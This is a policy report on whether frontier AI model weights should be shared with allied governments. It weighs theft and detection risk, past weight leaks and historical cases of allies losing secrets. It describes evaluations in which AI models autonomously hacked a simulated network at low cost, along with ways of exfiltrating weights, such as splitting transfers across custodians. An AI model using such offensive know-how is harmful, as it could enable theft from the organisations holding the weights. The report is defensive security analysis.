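A custodian that cannot prevent a theft may still detect it, and custodians may differ more in how well they detect thefts than in how well they prevent them. Suppose that the developer and four governments each have a 2% risk of theft, but that the developer would notice 80% of thefts and each government only 40%. The chance of at least one theft rises from 2% with the developer alone to 9.6% with all five. The chance of at least one unnoticed theft rises from 0.4% to 5.1%, nearly thirteenfold.

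Detection is most useful while the files are still moving. If a limit on outgoing data stretched the transfer to six months, a custodian that checked its traffic monthly would have several chances to stop it. But because the copies are identical, a thief inside all five networks could take a different fifth from each and finish in a little over five weeks. An alliance would therefore have to set a combined limit on outgoing data for all its members.

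If all the custodians held identical files, a stolen copy would not show who had lost it. Kunreuther and Heal note that investigators needed many months of forensic work to establish which bag had destroyed flight 103 and where it came from, and they doubt that liability works well when causes are so expensive to trace. Governments that could blame one another for a leak would have less reason to spend money preventing it. A developer might give each custodian a slightly different version of the weights so that a leaked copy could be traced, unless the thief altered it enough to remove the differences.

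More custodians can also help with detection. If each has a 50% chance of noticing an attempt on its own systems, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five will notice an attacker who tries them all. The others benefit only if that custodian tells them, which means admitting to its allies that intruders reached it.

### Attacks by AI

Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) show how cheap some of this work may become. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports how two OpenAI models performed against Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. The network represents a firm doing sensitive commercial research, and AISI had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised it without human help in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of the runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every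 time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

Progress had been fast. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier, much easier AISI network, and it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

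Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists several ways in which the conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network had automated defences but no security team watching and responding. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials, so they began much like an intruder who already had a foothold. The result therefore bears more directly on how far an intruder could get after entering through a careless ally than on how hard it is to get in. The test also did not involve moving terabytes of weights past a limit on outgoing data. AISI nevertheless regards the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

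Results on real products were more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the AI security company Irregular, found that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult class. An attacker using such a model could probably breach a custodian with ordinary corporate defences, but may still be unable to breach one with very well-hardened systems.

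The $10,000 that RAND allots to a single professional opportunist would pay for about 59 successful runs at $168 each, or nearly a dozen for each of five custodians. This covers only the use of the model. A real attacker would also have to avoid detection and obtain a model without safeguards, and repeated runs of one model may keep failing for the same reason. Even so, such prices weaken the assumption that an attacker must choose among targets. If the cost of an operation fell from $10 million to $1 million and the weights were still worth $200 million, any custodian with more than a 0.5% chance of losing them would be worth attacking. The four strong custodians previously left alone would then face a combined risk of 7.8%, and adding the weak one would raise it to 21.6%. Cheaper attacks therefore strengthen the argument against extra custodians, including well-guarded ones.

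Criminals already have access to weaker tools. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, which it attributes largely to hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. None of the weaknesses they exploited were new, so the custodians in most danger for now are those that neglect routine maintenance. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that one long AISI network test cost about $85 with a closed Anthropic model and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download. Open models were about seven months behind the best closed ones on that network. AISI cautioned in July that the narrowing gap did not show whether open models would match the more recent jumps in ability.

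Defenders can use the same models. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used frontier models to search a test version of the institute's own cloud platform for errors. They found and fixed a previously unknown error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Custodians with common equipment could all benefit from such a discovery, if each had engineers free to make the repair. But an NCSC official whom Martin cites expects AI to help attackers more for now, because defenders cannot yet use it as freely.

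An ally can defend most of its networks in this way with remote access to a frontier model, so it does not need a usable copy. An isolated store of weights is the exception because it has no outside connection. A government that kept a copy in such a store would have to run the defending model there and give it enough access to find flaws but no way to take the weights out.

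## Leaks and safe transfers of AI model weights so far

The two best-known leaks of language-model weights both started with people the owners had allowed to have the files. But the recipients were researchers and a business customer, and the owners guarded these models far less closely than developers guard frontier models today.

### Two leaks by authorised recipients

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. It offered the weights only to researchers it approved case by case, CyberScoop reported at the time. Approved researchers received a usable copy under a licence that forbade commercial use. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Someone also proposed adding the link to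 Meta's GitHub page.

Meta could do little after the leak. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaker had left in the files a unique identifier meant for tracing leaks, but that Meta had taken no visible action several days later. Meta eventually sent copyright notices to sites that helped people download the model. By then the files were spreading by BitTorrent, in which downloaders pass pieces to one another, so Meta had no central site to close. In June, two American senators complained to Meta's chief executive that its vetting of recipients seemed to have been minimal (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). A month later, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

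Stricter vetting might only have delayed the leak. If Meta had approved 1,000 people and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of posting the files, the chance that at least one would do so would have been 63%. Leaking the files was also easy, because the largest LLaMA model takes up 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and a one-gigabit connection can send that in about 17 minutes.

The other leak was of a model from Mistral, a French AI company. Mistral had retrained Llama 2 and given the result to a few selected customers so that it could start working with them quickly, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat. In late January 2024 a compressed copy appeared on 4chan under the name Miqu. Mensch confirmed on 31 January that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it, Dataconomy reported. Llama 2 came out in July 2023, so the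 customer had held the weights for at most a little over six months.

In McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn*, Mensch said that Mistral licenses its weights so that customers' engineers can modify them at will, which means each such customer holds a usable copy. Mistral's watermark on the leaked version may have helped the company identify the customer, but could not help it recover the model. Mensch made light of the leak, suggesting in a comment under the posted files that the poster might credit Mistral. He said the model was old and had been distributed "quite openly". It could still compete with Mistral's newer products. According to The Decoder, it equalled or beat Mixtral, the company's strongest open model at the time, in most early tests by users.

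Both leaks came through outside recipients, so better defences against hackers would not have prevented them. These particular people could not have leaked the files if Meta and Mistral had kept them to themselves. But the cases are a poor guide to how often a government would lose a frontier model. A ministry would presumably keep the weights on guarded machines, and an official who posted them online could go to prison, whereas a LLaMA recipient could keep the files on an ordinary computer and risked little by sharing them.

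Frontier developers no longer send their best models to outside researchers on such terms, and most did not even then. Computing noted in 2023 that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI let outsiders use their latest models only over a network. Today a company usually either publishes a model's weights, which leaves nothing to steal, or keeps them and sells remote access. In April 2026, Anthropic let a limited number of companies use Claude Mythos Preview without giving them the model's files.

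### Deliveries to governments

OpenAI has made at least one exception, for the Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs American nuclear weapons. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in January 2025 that OpenAI would install its latest reasoning models on Venado, the laboratory's newest supercomputer. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* reports that an OpenAI representative arrived in May with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. The public had been able to use o3 over the internet for only about a month. Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that the model was running on a classified network by late August. According to Vox, the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet.

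Carrying the files by hand avoided sending them over a network. A thief would need a similar way to get them out, which might mean smuggling out a drive, bribing an administrator or finding a connection nobody knew about.

The arrangement also kept the number of copies down, because three nuclear weapons laboratories needed only one new store of weights. Researchers at Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore all use the model on Venado from their own desks, and OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) calls Venado a shared resource. The same approach is possible on a larger scale. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced in February 2026 that the company was adding ChatGPT to an American defence department platform with three million users. Almost none of those users need access to the weights.

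No loss of model weights from Los Alamos has become public. How strongly this counts against the argument that more copies multiply the risk of theft depends partly on whether the laboratory's staff can copy and alter the weights, or whether encryption and protective hardware prevent this. Neither the laboratory's August 2025 announcement nor OpenAI's account includes this information. If OpenAI sealed the model, the lack of a known loss is evidence about the safety of sealed hosting, but little evidence about the safety of usable copies.

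Los Alamos is also an unusually favourable case because it has guarded weapons secrets for eight decades and belongs to the government under whose laws OpenAI operates. An ally with less experience and a different legal system could be a much weaker custodian. Even American classified networks have flaws. In *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, Constantin (2026) reports an American official's statement that the model had found vulnerabilities in such systems. This was an authorised test, but a hostile state with a comparable model could look for the same kinds of flaw.

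Los Alamos's nineteen months without a known theft are almost useless for telling a strong custodian from a weak one, because even a badly protected laboratory could easily have the same record. A custodian with a 2% yearly chance of theft would get through that period safely 97% of the time, and one with a 15% chance would do so 77% of the time. If the weaker custodian noticed and reported only 40% of thefts, it would have a clean public record 91% of the time.

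Thieves may also have had little reason to steal o3. By December 2026 it was about twenty months old, and open models lag the best closed ones by much less than that, so a thief could probably download a better model for free. A government that received each new frontier model as soon as it was ready would be a far more attractive target.

Some isolated installations are outside the United States. Google sells a version of its Gemini models that runs on a customer's premises without an outside connection, and in August 2025 it named Singaporean government agencies among the users. Singapore is a close security partner of the United States, though not a treaty ally. Google supplies Gemini as part of a complete system of hardware and software, which is probably closer to sealed hosting than to handing over files. No theft from these installations is publicly known, but they are too recent for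 that to be strong evidence of security.

### Break-ins through partners in 2026

Intruders reached several AI companies through their partners in 2026, though no public account shows that they took a frontier model's weights.

The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April began on the day Anthropic announced the model, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The users belonged to a private online group that gathers information about unreleased models, The Next Web reported. One of them worked for a contractor to Anthropic. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, said the group guessed the model's location using information from an earlier breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to assess AI output. Mercor's attackers had got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool Mercor used, according to Tom's Hardware.

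A compromised free tool at one supplier thus helped outsiders reach one of the world's most restricted models through another supplier. Anthropic had not given either supplier the weights, and the group gained only the use of the model. Anthropic said it had no evidence that its own systems were affected. If a supplier had held a usable copy of the weights, the same group might have stolen it.

The Mercor breach also suggests how much data hackers can take from a poorly defended company. They allegedly took about four terabytes, enough to hold two copies of a trillion-parameter model. A custodian that could not stop a transfer of that size could not protect frontier weights, even if it chose its staff carefully.

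In October, attackers twice breached Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). First, a criminal group stole billing information and the credentials that people and programs use to gain access. Later that month, intruders reached Fireworks's research machines by attacking a cloud company that hosted them, and ran their own program on the machines. They took datasets and "other AI-related data". That phrase could include weights, but it is not evidence that the intruders took any. Fireworks mostly runs models that anyone can download, so a theft of weights would mainly affect customers who had made private versions.

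Fireworks told customers about the later breach on 9 November, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). That was sixteen days after the intruders reached its machines. A delay like this may still leave customers time to cancel cards and replace passwords if their billing data is stolen. If the intruders had taken weights, they could have made any number of copies before the owner found out.

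Governments also depend on contractors and cloud providers, though they might choose them more carefully than these companies did. A developer that gave its weights to a ministry would be trusting every supplier with access to the machines that held them. Inspecting the ministry's own building would not cover most of those suppliers.

### Thefts missing from the record

No confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights appears to have become public. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) explains that the companies were accused of training on the models' answers, not of stealing weights.

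At least one smaller company has had a model stolen that it had not shared with anyone. In October 2022, hackers broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, which sells AI-generated stories and images, and its image model was soon circulating online.

The leaks of LLaMA, Miqu and the NovelAI model are known because someone posted the models publicly. Enthusiasts and vandals do that, while a spy would keep the theft secret. The public record therefore probably overstates the share of losses caused by indiscreet recipients and understates the share caused by states. It cannot show whether most thefts, if there have been others, came through partners or through the developers themselves.

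Victims also keep quiet about breaches. In early 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed its technology. OpenAI told its employees and board that April but did not tell the public, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*, because no customer or partner data had been stolen and the hacker seemed to be a private individual. The press revealed the breach more than a year later. Nobody is believed to have obtained the company's algorithms or training data, so the loss was much smaller than if a model had been stolen. A government would often have stronger reasons for secrecy, since admitting a theft could embarrass it before its allies and reveal to the thief what its investigators knew.

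The developers' monitoring of their customers would not reveal a stolen copy either. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one, a case of illicit distillation, involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. This is mildly reassuring about the people who use those models through Anthropic's service, but someone running stolen weights on other machines would send Anthropic no traffic to examine.

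## What happened when allies shared other secrets and dangerous materials

Allied governments have shared atomic secrets, uranium technology and warplane designs since the 1940s, and historians and investigators have reconstructed several of the losses in detail. If the risk of theft depends mostly on the weakest custodian, most of these losses should have come through partners with worse security than the original owner, and the owner could have prevented most of them by not sharing.

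### The wartime atomic bomb

In August 1943 Britain merged its atomic bomb research into the much larger American effort, the Manhattan Project, and about two dozen scientists from Britain went to work at the new weapons laboratory in Los Alamos. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, this British Mission included the Nobel laureates James Chadwick and Niels Bohr, as well as Klaus Fuchs, who was a Soviet spy.

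Fuchs was a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933. He received British security clearance for bomb research in 1941 and moved to the American project in 1943, according to the History of Government blog's *What's the Context?* (2020). MI5, the British security service, had doubts about him, but Rudolf Peierls, the physicist who had recruited him, vouched for him. Kassimeris and Price explain in *'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (2023) that Britain cleared many scientists with communist sympathies during the war whom it would have refused in peacetime. The Americans accepted Britain's judgement, so a partner's lax vetting caused this loss.

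American vetting missed at least three other spies at Los Alamos. Theodore Hall, a physicist recruited from Harvard at 18, gave Soviet intelligence details of the implosion design, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied sketches of the moulds that shaped those explosives. Historians identified the third, an army engineer named Oscar Seborer, only in 2019. If the United States had admitted no British scientists, the Soviet Union would still have learned about implosion, but it would have learned less, because Fuchs understood the physics of the whole weapon.

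The British Mission does look worse relative to its size. If four spies had been scattered at random among 3,000 employees, a group of 24 would have had about a 3% chance of including any of them. Britain had also cleared Alan Nunn May, an atomic scientist who passed research to the Soviet Union. But the mission consisted almost entirely of scientists with wide access, whom Soviet intelligence had the most reason to recruit, so it should be compared with American scientists rather than the whole workforce.

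Allies also helped catch the spies Britain had missed. A Soviet defector in Canada exposed Nunn May in 1945. The security officer at Harwell, the British atomic research centre where Fuchs worked after the war, reported concerns about him in late 1946. MI5 watched Fuchs for several months but found nothing, because he had temporarily stopped meeting his Soviet contacts. American codebreakers reading old Soviet messages provided the evidence that identified him in 1949. By then he had given away everything he knew about the wartime bomb.

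The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, often called the McMahon Act, stopped the sharing of atomic secrets with Britain and every other country more than three years before Fuchs's arrest in February 1950. The law could not take back what the spies had already delivered. It also did not stop Britain from building its own bomb, which it tested in 1952, becoming a second Western custodian whose security the United States did not oversee. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, finds that American secrecy had no demonstrable effect on the Soviet programme's progress. The Soviets exploded their first bomb in 1949.

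Fuchs's exposure made it harder for Britain to regain access. To convince the Americans that its security had improved, the British government introduced positive vetting, in which officials investigate a person's background instead of only checking existing files. The new suspicion also harmed innocent people. MI5 tapped Peierls's telephone and opened his letters, and Kassimeris and Price describe how the careers of several of Fuchs's colleagues suffered.

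In 1958 Congress let the United States share nuclear weapons information again, but only with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own weapons. Britain had by then tested a hydrogen bomb. The agreement Britain and the United States signed that year lets the United States supply nuclear material for British weapons, and they last amended it in 2024, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026).

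The American condition limited the additional damage a leak in Britain could do, because a thief there could already have stolen comparable British secrets. Few allies that might receive frontier weights today have a comparable model of their own, so a similar rule would exclude most of them.

### Khan and the centrifuge partnership

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands signed the Treaty of Almelo in March 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together. These machines spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and can produce either reactor fuel or bomb material. The governments presented their joint company, Urenco, partly as a way to keep the technology from spreading.

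In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner. He never worked directly for Urenco, but he spent a short time as a translator at the enrichment plant in Almelo, where he reportedly handled German as well as Dutch designs. Bannink, a researcher at the Laka Foundation, a nuclear energy documentation centre, recounts that Khan's colleague Frits Veerman saw secret centrifuge drawings at Khan's home and began warning others in 1974. Khan went on holiday to Pakistan in 1975 and did not come back.

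The partners had a rule that should have stopped him: nobody from a fourth country could see confidential information without the consent of a joint committee of the three governments. The energy minister Norman Lamont told the British Parliament that the Dutch had never sought this consent for Khan (Hansard, 1979). They also did not tell the committee that he had left, and reported the apparent breach only long afterwards. The three governments had agreed on minimum standards, but each was responsible for applying them at home, so Britain and Germany depended on the Dutch to tell them when a Dutch subcontractor broke the rules.

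The first official notice came in June 1979, about three and a half years after Khan's departure. In the meantime, a British company had sold Pakistan some twenty inverters, which control the speed of centrifuges. It shipped them in August 1978, three months before Britain began to require export licences for such equipment. Tam Dalyell, the member of Parliament who had called the debate, argued that Britain would probably have recognised what Pakistan was buying if it had been warned earlier.

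How much Khan took remains unclear. Argos (2004), a Dutch investigative radio programme, obtained a secret government report from July 1979 that concluded he had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge FDO possessed. This probably included the 4M, then the most modern design. In the more guarded version the government published in 1980, investigators could not prove that Khan had deliberately taken secrets but thought it plausible that Pakistan had obtained them through him, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*. In 2004 Khan admitted selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran.

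Of these cases, this one best fits the claim about the weakest custodian, but the fit is imperfect. The Netherlands had been developing centrifuges since the 1950s, so Khan could still have joined FDO and copied the Dutch machine if Britain and Germany had never worked with the Dutch. The partnership gave him access to the German designs as well. Dutch carelessness also may not have been the only cause. Ruud Lubbers, the economics minister in 1975, said thirty years later that the Netherlands had twice let Khan go under pressure from the CIA. If he was right, the United States, which had the most powerful intelligence service in the wider alliance, helped Khan escape.

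After the affair, the joint committee decided that its rules were adequate in principle but that members had applied them poorly. It increased monitoring and asked each country's security authorities for regular reports. The British government said that the partners had tightened how they applied the rules "to prevent a repetition" (Hansard, 1980).

A similar theft followed within about ten years, this time on the German side. Between 1985 and 1990, two former employees of MAN, an engineering company that was the main shareholder in Urenco's German partner, copied drawings of the TC11, a newer centrifuge than any Khan had seen, and sold them to Iraq. According to *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013), since at least the mid-1990s the three countries have protected data through a common system backed by their police and counterintelligence services.

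### Centrifuges in a black box

Urenco later found a way to put centrifuges in other countries without handing over the designs. A separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), owns the classified know-how and supplies the machines. A plant's operator feeds in uranium and collects the enriched product, but does not learn how the centrifuges work inside or how to make them. A treaty that the three governments signed with France in 2005 bars ETC's shareholders, including Urenco, which owns half of the firm, from any classified information beyond what they need to run their plants safely.

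Urenco has operated such a plant in New Mexico since 2010. Hibbs and Rengifo describe a few "gray" areas, in which ETC gave selected design information to American safety regulators, a small number of people at Urenco's American subsidiary and workers assembling centrifuges. Even supplying sealed machines therefore meant vetting some new people, though far fewer than transferring the drawings would have.

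*Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017) judges the black-box approach a viable way to use sensitive technology without spreading it. No theft of designs from these plants has become public. But the American and French plants are an easy test, because both countries already had nuclear weapons and enrichment experience. A host like Pakistan in the 1970s would have had a much stronger motive to open the machines.

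Keeping centrifuge manufacture separate also gives the partners some control over what a host does later. In June 2026 the British government asked Urenco to help it produce fuel for military reactors, apparently because it was unsure of future American supplies. The International Panel on Fissile Materials finds that the treaties do not forbid Britain from building a dedicated plant, but that Germany, the Netherlands or France could block the supply of centrifuges by voting against it within ETC. The panel expects them to approve, but Britain still needs their cooperation after more than fifty years in the partnership.

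### Stolen data on the F-35

The F-35 is an American fighter jet that several allies helped to pay for and now fly. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, buys parts from more than a thousand suppliers in many countries, and each supplier needs some of the technical data. As a result, far more organisations hold F-35 secrets than there are governments in the programme.

In July 2016 an intruder got into the network of one of these suppliers, an Australian aerospace engineering firm with about fifty employees. The authorities learned of it only in November and began repairs in December, according to The New Daily's *Hacker codenamed 'Alf' stole data from defence subcontractor* (2017). The intruder took about 30 gigabytes, including data on the F-35 and on the P-8 surveillance aircraft. Some of the firm's internet-facing services still had the default passwords "admin" and "guest". The intruder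 was still active on the network when Australia's cyber security agency discovered the breach, according to the agency's report, quoted in Graham Cluley's *F-35 fighter jet secrets stolen from Australian defence contractor in 'extensive' hack* (2017).

The case became public in October 2017, when journalists reported it, including Morris (2017) in *Hackers Stole Restricted F-35 Data From an Australian Contractor*. Australia's defence industry minister said that the stolen data were commercial and not classified. But an official of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, said that much of the material fell under American arms-export rules, according to CGTN's *Data on F-35 fighters, P-8 aircraft stolen in Australia defense hack* (2017).

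A small foreign partner with careless security had lost American data, as the claim about the weakest custodian predicts, but American firms had already lost more. In 2009 officials told reporters that intruders had copied several terabytes of data about the F-35's design and electronics from contractors' computers, roughly a hundred times the volume taken in Australia. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in California to conspiring to steal data on American military aircraft, including the F-35, from defence contractors. Volume is a crude measure, because one page on radar may matter more than a thousand on landing gear, but keeping Australia out of the programme would not have kept the F-35's secrets safe.

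The partnership kept its members, and the American and Australian governments responded mainly by checking suppliers more closely. The American defence department had required contractors to meet a common cybersecurity standard by the end of 2017, but largely relied on them to report their own compliance. Since late 2025 it has been phasing in a requirement that many of them get an outside assessment. Australia revised its security programme for defence suppliers in 2019.

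A company like this would not hold a usable copy of a frontier model, but it might maintain the network or backup system at a site that did. In those four months, the intruder could have copied two terabytes at about 1.5 megabits per second, less than one video call can use.

### Smallpox in fewer freezers

Smallpox virus is closer to model weights than a blueprint is, because anyone who has a small sample and the right equipment can make more. In the 1970s the World Health Organization (WHO) set out to reduce the number of places that held it. *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox*, a chapter of the WHO's history of the eradication campaign, states that the risk of escape falls as fewer laboratories hold the virus, and the same reasoning would apply to AI weights.

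| Date | Laboratories known to hold smallpox virus |
|---|---|
| 1975 | 75 |
| July 1977 | 18 |
| End of 1978 | 13 |
| End of 1979 | 7 |
| End of 1980 | 6 |
| End of 1981 | 4 |
| End of 1982 | 3 |
| End of 1983 | 2 |

Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught smallpox in August 1978, ten months after the last natural case. She worked in the same building as a laboratory that studied the virus. Parker died in September. She had infected her mother, who survived. The head of the laboratory, Henry Bedson, killed himself. Nobody has established for certain how the virus reached Parker.

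The Birmingham laboratory was one of the weaker custodians of smallpox. The WHO had rejected its application to become an official smallpox centre, partly over safety, and the laboratory was due to stop the work by the end of the year. But Britain was scientifically advanced and had strict rules for the time, so a ranking of countries by competence would probably have put it near the top without revealing the weakness at Birmingham.

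Most of the laboratories that gave up the virus did so before the death that is often remembered as the reason for gathering it into two places. Between 1975 and 1983, 73 laboratories gave up their stocks, 57 of them by July 1977. The WHO had written to 823 virus laboratories and searched the scientific literature for others that might have samples. Most directors agreed to destroy or transfer their stocks when asked. The Birmingham outbreak helped persuade reluctant directors, especially in Europe, where five of the eight remaining laboratories disposed of their stocks during 1979.

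The laboratories complied easily partly because they were giving up little. Many had kept the virus only for comparison when diagnosing suspected cases, and eradication removed that need. South Africa held out until scientists had cloned the virus's genetic material in harmless fragments that could be used for research. Allied governments would want frontier weights for daily use, so they would resist much more if asked to do without a copy or return one.

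The two remaining centres, in Atlanta and Moscow, also had to become safer. Each built a new high-security laboratory, which took more than three years to construct and test, and work with the live smallpox virus stopped in the meantime. WHO still manages inspections of the two official stores, one of which Russia moved from Moscow to Siberia in 1994.

Copies of the smallpox virus survived elsewhere even as the number of official custodians fell. Several laboratories found virus in their freezers after telling the WHO in good faith that they had none. In 1979 forgotten stocks turned up in California and Tanzania. In July 2014, workers clearing a storage room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health, near Washington, found six vials of smallpox virus that had sat there since about the 1950s. Tests showed that at least two still contained live virus. The United States had this unguarded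 stock in a government laboratory even though it ran one of the two authorised stores and had helped lead the eradication campaign.

Inspecting storage sites would not necessarily reveal what a custodian did with its own stock, either. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, said after moving to the United States that the Soviet Union had produced tonnes of smallpox for use as a weapon. If he was right, one of the two governments chosen to guard the virus was secretly preparing to spread it, without any theft having taken place.

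### Losses from the strongest member

The United States has the largest intelligence budget in its alliances and some of the strictest formal rules, yet two of the best-known leaks of allied secrets came from inside its own system. In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked for a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor in Hawaii, copied classified files and gave many of them to journalists. Congressional investigators later estimated that he had copied about 1.5 million documents. They included tens of thousands from Britain's electronic intelligence agency, so British secrets could leak through an American contractor however well Britain guarded its own copies.

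Jack Teixeira was a 21-year-old computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard. In 2022 and 2023 he posted classified documents to an online chat group, including material on Ukraine's defences and on allied governments. He pleaded guilty and in November 2024 was sentenced to 15 years in prison. Air Force investigators found that people in his unit had seen him looking at intelligence he did not need and had failed to report all they knew.

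Both men had wide access because they maintained computer systems. Neither needed to hold a senior post or understand what the systems held. A government that received a frontier model would need similar technicians, as the developer already does. After Snowden's leak, the NSA said it would replace most of its administrators with automated systems and require two people to approve certain administrator actions. RAND's recommendations for protecting weights are based on similar reasoning.

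These cases do not show that American security is worse than that of its allies. In 2013 about five million Americans held security clearances. If each cleared person in a large state had a one in a million chance of causing a serious leak in a given year, five million of them would cause an average of five leaks a year. A small ally with 50,000 cleared people, each ten times as likely to cause a serious leak, would average one every two years, a tenth as many.

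With model weights, the large state's advantage in numbers could disappear, because a developer and a ministry might each give a few dozen people direct access. The quality of vetting would then matter more than it does in an intelligence system with millions of members.

### Contractors, insiders and nationality

Khan, Snowden and the Australian firm all worked for someone other than the government or consortium whose secrets they held. Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Teixeira were insiders whom a government had cleared. British, Dutch, German, Australian and American security all failed at some point. An alliance trying to predict its next loss would therefore learn more from listing everyone with access and who checks them than from ranking its members by reputation.

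The number of member governments still matters, because each new member brings its own suppliers and technicians, some of whom will be careless. In the Khan affair, national control of security also allowed the Dutch government to keep its partners uninformed for years. But sharing nothing would have prevented only some of the losses. Keeping Fuchs out would have left Hall and Greenglass in place, and the F-35's American contractors would have been just as vulnerable without Australia.

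The rate of theft cannot be estimated from famous failures, because partnerships that kept their secrets attract less attention. Some losses also take decades to emerge. Hall was not publicly known as a spy until the mid-1990s, about fifty years after he spied, and he was never prosecuted. Agencies in smaller countries may have suffered similar losses that no one has discovered.

### How weights differ

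Turning blueprints into a weapon takes years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Fuchs delivered the design, even though it already had a large programme. Pakistan had to build factories and buy parts abroad, which gave other governments time to tighten their export controls. Someone who steals a usable copy of weights and already has the chips can start running the model within days. If a partner reported the theft three and a half years late, as the Dutch did, the report would come long after the damage.

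Someone who steals a model's weights also gets the complete secret, unlike most people who steal documents. The Australian supplier had only part of the F-35's data, and most of the people who built the atomic bomb knew only their own piece of it. Dividing knowledge this way limits what one traitor can take. But a custodian that runs a model by itself needs all of its weights, so an alliance can't give a less trusted ally only a harmless portion unless it adopts split custody.

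Other differences make weights easier to protect. Fuchs and Hall carried much of what they gave away in their heads, where no search at the gate could have found it. Nobody can memorise the trillion numbers in a model's weights, so a thief has to take them out through a cable or on a device, and a custodian can watch both. People can also use a model without access to its weights, whereas scientists designing a bomb had to understand how it worked. The black-box arrangement may therefore suit AI better than centrifuges, which their hosts could in principle take apart and measure.

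Weights also become outdated quickly. By contrast, the centrifuge designs Khan took in the 1970s were still useful to Iran and Libya decades later, and smallpox has become more dangerous as fewer people have been vaccinated. Open models soon catch up, so a custodian that prevents theft for a year or two protects most of a model's commercial value. An older stolen model might still help someone who wants to do harm and has no better one.

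Taking back a shared copy of model weights would be harder than taking back most of these secrets. A supplier can stop delivering centrifuges or enriched uranium, and inspectors can watch a laboratory destroy its vials, even if they miss a forgotten box. A government that already runs the weights on its own machines needs no further deliveries, and it could not prove to its partners that it had deleted every copy.

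## Whether pooling can raise every custodian's security

An ally's partners have the most influence over its security before they give it a usable copy, because a copy is so hard to take back. Governments that want frontier models badly enough may agree to reforms they would otherwise put off. Members of an alliance could also pay jointly for expensive protections, inspect one another's sites and help private developers screen their staff. Some might give up their own national projects in favour of a single well-defended one. Supporters of pooling hope that these gains would outweigh the risk from having more places to steal from.

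### Reform as the price of entry

Australia changed its criminal law to get easier access to American military technology. In September 2021 Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a partnership to share submarine technology and other advanced equipment, but American law still required a licence for many transfers. In December 2023 Congress offered the two allies an exemption if the State Department found their export controls comparable to American ones. The department put off its decision in April 2024 and approved both countries in August, and the exemption began on 1 September.

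By then Australia had passed a law that made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to pass controlled military technology to many foreigners inside Australia without a permit. The law also covered some resales between other countries. Britain's case is weaker evidence that conditions work, because its main reform, the National Security Act 2023, became law before Congress set the test.

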